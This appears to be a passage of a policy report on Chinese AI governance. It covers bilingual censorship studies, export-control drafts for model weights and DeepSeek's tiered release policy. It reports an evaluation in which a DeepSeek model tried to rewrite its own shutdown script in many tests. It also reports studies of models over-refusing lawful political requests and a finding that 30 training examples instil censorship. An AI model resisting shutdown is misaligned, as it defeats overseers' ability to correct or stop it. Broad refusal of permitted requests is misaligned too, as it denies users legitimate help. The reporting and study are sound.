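In *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models*, Ko (2026) asked 17 models ten questions about Taiwan in Traditional Chinese and English, and found a different pattern. DeepSeek R1 and Alibaba's Qwen3 Max scored zero out of ten in both languages. DeepSeek Chat passed five questions in Chinese but only one in English, which Ko suggests may reflect deliberate propaganda for foreign readers. The evidence for that is thin, because the gap is only four questions. Ko calculates a p-value of 0.046, but an exact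 version of the same test gives 0.125. Ko, a member of Taiwan's legislature, also passed answers only if they acknowledged Taiwan's sovereignty and self-government, so the scores measure agreement with a political position as well as willingness to answer.

Ko accessed all the models through a cloud service and lists this as a limitation. Some of Qwen3 Max's failures were server errors, which point to a filter, while others were answers repeating Beijing's position. The benchmark therefore can't show how a downloaded copy would behave.

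### Regulation, training data and caution

Political behaviour in the weights can come from training data as well as from the filing tests. Models trained on Chinese text absorb the views of state media and miss what censors have removed. Western models show signs of this too. In *‘Multi-part case study on China’s media’*, Osmonbekov (2026) reports that GPT-4o and Claude Opus gave answers friendlier to Beijing in Chinese than in English.

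Pan and Xu tried to separate these influences by asking nine models 145 questions about Chinese politics, mostly in both languages. When asked in Chinese, the four Chinese models refused 10% to 60% of the time, and the others no more than 2.8%. Refusal rates differed much more between Chinese and foreign developers than between languages, which suggests that training data is not the whole explanation. The gap between developers shrank on 30 less sensitive questions, which counts against a general difference in quality or commercial aims. ChatGLM refused least often of the Chinese models, and the version tested was released before the Interim Measures took effect. Its academic origins might also explain its lower refusal rate, and Pan and Xu do not claim to show that regulation caused the refusals.

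Training data and regulation partly overlap as explanations, because a developer that rejects sources under the 5% rule is changing its training data to meet the standard.

Companies may also restrict more than the rules demand. *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested four Chinese models with requests for help with lawful, peaceful political activity, changing only the place names and the word for the government. The models refused 86.1% of English requests set in China and 24.0% of identical requests set in a foreign democracy. American models refused 22.9% and 0%, a smaller gap. The Chinese models even refused about 54% of requests to organise people in support of the government. When asked in Chinese, the Chinese models refused less openly, but 23% of their political answers deflected the request (for instance, by directing the user to official channels),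 compared with 2% in English.

The Chinese models also refused 42% of requests that criticised a government without organising anyone. Three of the four could reliably distinguish criticism from mobilisation when asked to classify the requests, so an inability to tell the two apart does not explain their refusals. Liu and colleagues suggest that developers may make models refuse broadly because the consequences for them are worse when a model gives a prohibited answer than when it refuses a harmless request. They also consider training data and spillover from other safety training as explanations, but cannot tell which is right or how much of the behaviour is in the weights.

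Differences between DeepSeek's models suggest that the law gives developers considerable discretion. Naseh and colleagues found that DeepSeek-V3, run through Microsoft's Azure cloud, censored about 13.4% of the prompts that R1 always censored. Choosing the prompts by R1's behaviour exaggerates the gap, but DeepSeek released the two models within about two months of each other, under the same rules.

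### Untested versions and later changes

A filing covers the model behind a service, but a developer may publish several versions of that model. One is often a base model, which has been trained on large amounts of text but not yet trained to follow instructions and refuse requests. Others may be smaller models or checkpoints saved earlier in training. The 2025 standard requires a provider to repeat its safety assessment after important updates. It does not require this for versions that the provider publishes but never offers as a service, so those versions may never have gone through the content tests.

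The distilled R1 models have low censorship rates, which shows how much versions can differ, but a few training examples can be enough to pass the behaviour on. When Naseh and colleagues added 30 censored answers about Taiwan to a set of 1,000 training examples, the resulting model censored its answers to 191 of 200 new questions on the subject. A downloader therefore needs to test the exact version it plans to use, in each language its users will speak.

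Anyone who has the weights can also change this behaviour through further fine-tuning. Neither TC260 text holds the original publisher responsible for what others do to its model, or requires testing whether safety training survives such changes. Inside China, whoever offers the altered model to the public bears those duties. If someone abroad changes the model for use outside China, the standard does not expressly make the original laboratory responsible for the result.

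## Sending weights abroad and the developer's own checks

The CAC's rules barely address model weights that a Chinese laboratory uploads for worldwide download, but export law applies to the transfer of the technology itself. China keeps a catalogue of technologies that companies may not export or may export only with a licence. In October 2026, the government proposed adding large AI models to it.

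### A draft catalogue and a duty already in force

In Announcement No. 48 of 16 October, the commerce ministry, 商务部 (2026), and the science ministry proposed adding 40 technologies to the catalogue, 23 of them in AI and the rest in biomedicine and solar power. They told companies to register exports of those technologies from that day on, without waiting for the revised catalogue, and invited comments on the proposal until 15 November.

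No final catalogue was publicly known as of 5 December 2026. Until one takes effect, the new entries don't require anyone to get an export licence, but the duty to register still applies.

A company must file an export registration before it transfers ownership of a listed technology abroad, licenses the technology for use abroad, or comes under foreign ownership or control. The ministry can add other cases by notice. The company must provide details of itself, the recipient, the destination, the technology and its use, and the expected value of the deal. The announcement sets no waiting period and does not require approval for the export.

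This procedure suits a contract with a known customer better than a public upload, which has no single recipient or destination. But an open licence allows people abroad to use the technology, so the first release of a listed model probably counts as licensing it for use abroad.

The first reported registrations support that reading. On 23 October 玉渊谭天, a social media account linked to the state broadcaster, published *“中国AI禁令”是怎么回事* (2026), a commentary on the draft. It reported that DeepSeek and another leading developer, MiniMax, had registered without difficulty and then completed open-source releases and overseas licensing. The commentary named no source, and no statement from the ministry or either company has surfaced to confirm the report.

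### Which models the draft would cover

The draft would prohibit exports of 14 technologies and restrict exports of 26, for which companies could apply for a licence. 荣 (2026), in *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球*, sets out the tests for core large-model technology. Meeting any one of them would make the technology restricted:

- at least 10^26 floating-point operations (individual calculations) of computing
- at least 2 trillion parameters
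- capability that ranks among the top ten in the world

Suppose a laboratory has a model with 1 trillion parameters, of which 32 billion are active at a time, and has trained it on 20 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). Many large models work this way, using only a fraction of their parameters to process each token. A common rule of thumb puts training compute at six operations per active parameter per token:

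6 × 32 billion × 20 trillion ≈ 3.8 × 10^24 operations

That is less than 4% of the compute threshold. The laboratory would have to train the same design on about 520 trillion tokens to reach it. The model also has only half the parameters that the size test requires, so the ranking test is the only one of the three it could meet.

The ranking is also the hardest test to plan for. A laboratory knows its model's size before training starts, but it can't know the model's rank until it has compared the finished model with its rivals, and a competitor's next release may change that rank. Under the interim rules, companies must judge for themselves whether their technology is on the list.

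The draft could also cover the same model because of its training data. 玉渊谭天 explains that the draft would prohibit exports of models trained on China's "core data" and restrict exports of those trained on "important data", whatever their size. Both are legal categories for data that bears on national security or other major public interests, and core data is the more sensitive.

AI agents, which plan and carry out tasks with software tools, have separate entries. According to 荣, one test covers planning technology that can break a task into at least 20 linked steps, with 80% accuracy in dividing the task and 90% success on the steps. Another covers systems that coordinate at least 60 agents at once. A laboratory that publishes agent software alongside its weights would have to check both.

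荣 puts Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max and Baidu's ERNIE 5.0 above 2 trillion parameters. DeepSeek-V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion but ranks in the global top ten. The size test is likely to matter more than the compute test for models of this kind. *China's AI Giants Embrace Open Weights, Putting Pressure on Closed-Source Rivals* (Lv, 2026) reported that Alibaba released the weights of Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B in August. The name indicates 2.4 trillion parameters with 95 billion active, and a model of that design would need about 175 trillion training tokens to reach 10^26 operations.

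### How the export rules treat openness

Since the draft would cover several of China's leading models, its effect on open weights depends on the exceptions. In a statement issued with the announcement, the commerce ministry's spokesperson said that open-source releases of AI technology would qualify for automatic licences, which would let companies export almost as soon as they file a declaration. Technology already made public through open-source release or academic papers would fall outside the controls. 财新网's *中国限制或禁止出口AI、生物医药和光伏三领域共40项技术* (2026) likewise reports that the draft would exempt past releases and give future ones automatic licences.

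An automatic licence presumably helps only with restricted technology, because companies may not export prohibited technology at all. If so, a model trained on core data could not lawfully be released openly. Publishing one version of a model also does not bring an unreleased successor or an undisclosed training method under the exclusion for public technology.

The ministry counts a transfer as an export if it moves restricted technology from China to another country. The spokesperson did not count foreign use of a model through an API, app, website or software subscription as an export, because customers receive only the model's answers. Installing a restricted model on servers abroad counts, although a company that uses its own overseas cloud could get an automatic licence. Lightweight versions that run on a user's device are exempt, even though their weights leave China.

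The CAC's rules have almost the reverse pattern, covering the hosted service and leaving the file largely alone.

| Activity | CAC rules | Export registration, in force | Draft catalogue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot or API for the mainland public | Filing or CAC registration if Article 17 applies | None | Not an export |
| API or app only for users abroad | Outside Article 2 | Not among the listed cases | Not an export |
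| First release of a listed model's weights | No clear filing duty | Probably required | Automatic licence if restricted |
| Weights already public | No clear filing duty | Excluded | Excluded |
| Unreleased listed model installed on a foreign customer's servers | Outside Article 2 unless it serves the mainland public | Required if the company licenses or transfers the technology | Licence if restricted |

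A laboratory may need to deal with both authorities over the same model, because a CAC filing does not settle whether the model may be exported and export registration does not permit the laboratory to serve the Chinese public.

### Does the draft threaten open releases?

Reports before October pointed to stricter controls. RANE's *Beijing Explores Potential Export Restrictions on Advanced AI Models* (2026) relays a Reuters report from July that officials were discussing restrictions on advanced models, possibly including open-weight ones. According to OODA Loop's *China weighs tighter export controls on AI models and chips*, the commerce ministry talked to Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu about limiting foreign downloads of their model weights while still letting foreign users access the models as a service. The October draft still allowed access as a service, but it provided automatic licences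 for open releases instead of the limits discussed in those talks.

Catherine Thorbecke's Straits Times column *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)* (2026) nevertheless describes anxiety among the start-ups and research institutions abroad that rely on Chinese models. Thorbecke argues that Beijing is not cutting off the supply now but is making clear that it can.

玉渊谭天 defends the draft as routine work that sets boundaries, and notes that the ministry gave more detail on what it would not control than on what it would. The commentary also argues that openness and safety are compatible, because outsiders can check a model whose weights are public, and safety testing takes far fewer chips than the tens of thousands that training a leading model may take.

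The draft's present terms are lenient towards open releases, and the registrations reported in October suggest that the interim system has not stopped them. But Thorbecke has a point about the longer term. Even with an automatic licence, the laboratory must declare its release to the ministry, and officials could later withdraw automatic treatment for certain models without building a new system. The ministry has already said it will adjust the catalogue as technology develops.

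### DeepSeek's own release policy

Neither set of rules covers how a laboratory should decide whether a model is too dangerous to publish. On 3 December 2026 DeepSeek published a 12-page summary of its policy for that decision. In *刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源*, 程 (2026) reports that it covers four risks: cyberattacks, chemical and biological harm, harmful manipulation, and loss of control. The 31 risks in the 2025 national standard do not include weapons or cyberattacks, so DeepSeek is testing for dangers that a CAC filing may not examine.

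DeepSeek says it remains committed to open weights, but it will approve hosting and weight release separately. Approval for its website or API does not automatically qualify a model for download (ChinaTechNews, *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI*, 2026).

The company sorts each candidate model into one of three tiers by comparing it with the strongest downloadable model and with the leading models available only through controlled services. It does this separately for each risk. 赵 (2026) notes in *DeepSeek为开源划分“门槛”* that a model's overall ranking doesn't affect its tier.

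| Tier | Capability in the risk area | Condition for releasing weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight model | Release allowed after the applicable safety tests |
| L2 | Equal to or above the strongest open-weight model, but below the frontier | Further risk analysis, strict safeguards and approval by the company's ethics committee |
| L3 | Equal to or above the frontier | No release unless analysis shows a documented safety margin; committee approval also required |

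The hypothetical model from the export example might fall below the strongest open model on three risks but match it in cyberattack capability. DeepSeek would then put it in L2 for cyberattack risk and could not publish the weights without the committee's approval, even though the model is far below the draft catalogue's size and compute thresholds.

For L2 models, DeepSeek prioritizes safeguards that still work after release and considers publishing in stages. The committee has at least seven members, drawn from management and teams including safety, law and product.

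DeepSeek also tests models without its hosted service's filters, but accounts of the policy differ on how widely this applies. 程 lists this testing as one of the conditions for L2, while 赵 and Yicai's *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核* (2026) report that every model the company plans to release must go through it.

DeepSeek commissioned Concordia AI, a Chinese safety organisation, to assess DeepSeek-V4-Pro-0813, and Concordia published the results on 25 November. ChinaTechNews reports that a DeepSeek model tried to rewrite its own shutdown script in 40% of tests without the provider's guardrails and in 12% with them. Testing only the hosted service would have missed most of that behaviour.

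One weakness of the tiers is that their reference point moves. If a competitor publishes a stronger model, a candidate in L2 can drop to L1 without becoming any safer, on the reasoning that another release adds little danger when an equally capable model is already available. DeepSeek's risk estimates are supposed to record a release's cumulative contribution as well as its marginal one, which may partly correct for this.

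The policy is also voluntary, and DeepSeek itself decides how large a safety margin is enough. Yicai questions whether companies will keep such promises when safety conflicts with commercial interests. DeepSeek plans to monitor public reports and take feedback after release. It also plans to cover the four risks in its licences and acceptable-use terms, although the MIT licence it mainly uses doesn't limit how people use a model.

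### What might lead to a clampdown

The government has reason to keep supporting open releases, which Cheung and Wang describe as a way to offset American controls on advanced chips, because developers around the world help improve the models. In July 2026 Xi Jinping called for China to "encourage open source and openness", but also to "ensure security and controllability". Webster takes the two statements together as a sign that officials have not decided how to balance openness with security and control.

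Webster doubts that political dissent will change the government's position on open models, although many observers expect it to. Anyone who wanted to use an open model to organise opposition, he argues, would still have to reach people over Chinese platforms that verify identities and monitor users. The most capable models can also need millions of dollars' worth of hardware, and their weights already carry some political restrictions. Officials are probably confident that they can control the domestic internet with or without open models.

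Webster thinks it "entirely possible" that cyber risk will change officials' minds, though it had not done so by August. A model that helped criminals or foreign states attack Chinese systems would be a direct security problem, and an attack elsewhere could damage China's reputation. Sources disagree on how close Chinese models are to enabling such attacks. An American and British government analysis that Webster cites rated their offensive cyber abilities well behind those of the best US models. RANE, however, describes Z.ai's GLM 5.2 as almost as good at finding software vulnerabilities as Mythos, an Anthropic model known for that ability.

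The October draft, which came two months after Webster's article, fits this ranking of the risks. It would prohibit exports of AI technology for generating malicious code and restrict technology that helps find vulnerabilities. The commerce ministry's spokesperson justified the AI controls by citing the danger of attacks on critical infrastructure and did not mention dissent.

Other analysts put more weight on the chance of tighter control. Meinhardt and Nong (2025), in *Beyond DeepSeek*, warned that nothing guarantees continued government support for open weights. Before the October draft appeared, Gradient Flow's *What We Actually Know About China's AI Export Controls* advised companies that depend on Chinese models to keep a backup provider, since future releases might not be downloadable everywhere at once. These are mainly arguments for being prepared. They rest largely on reported meetings,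 and the most restrictive ideas from those meetings were left out of the draft.

Webster also expects Chinese officials to have some warning of new dangers. The usual Silicon Valley estimate puts the leading open Chinese models roughly six months behind the American ones, so a new danger would probably appear in the United States first. Officials could then block a particular release or require specific safeguards. Webster reports that Vinh Nguyen of the Council on Foreign Relations thinks a major incident could lead Beijing to stop the most advanced open releases while still allowing others.
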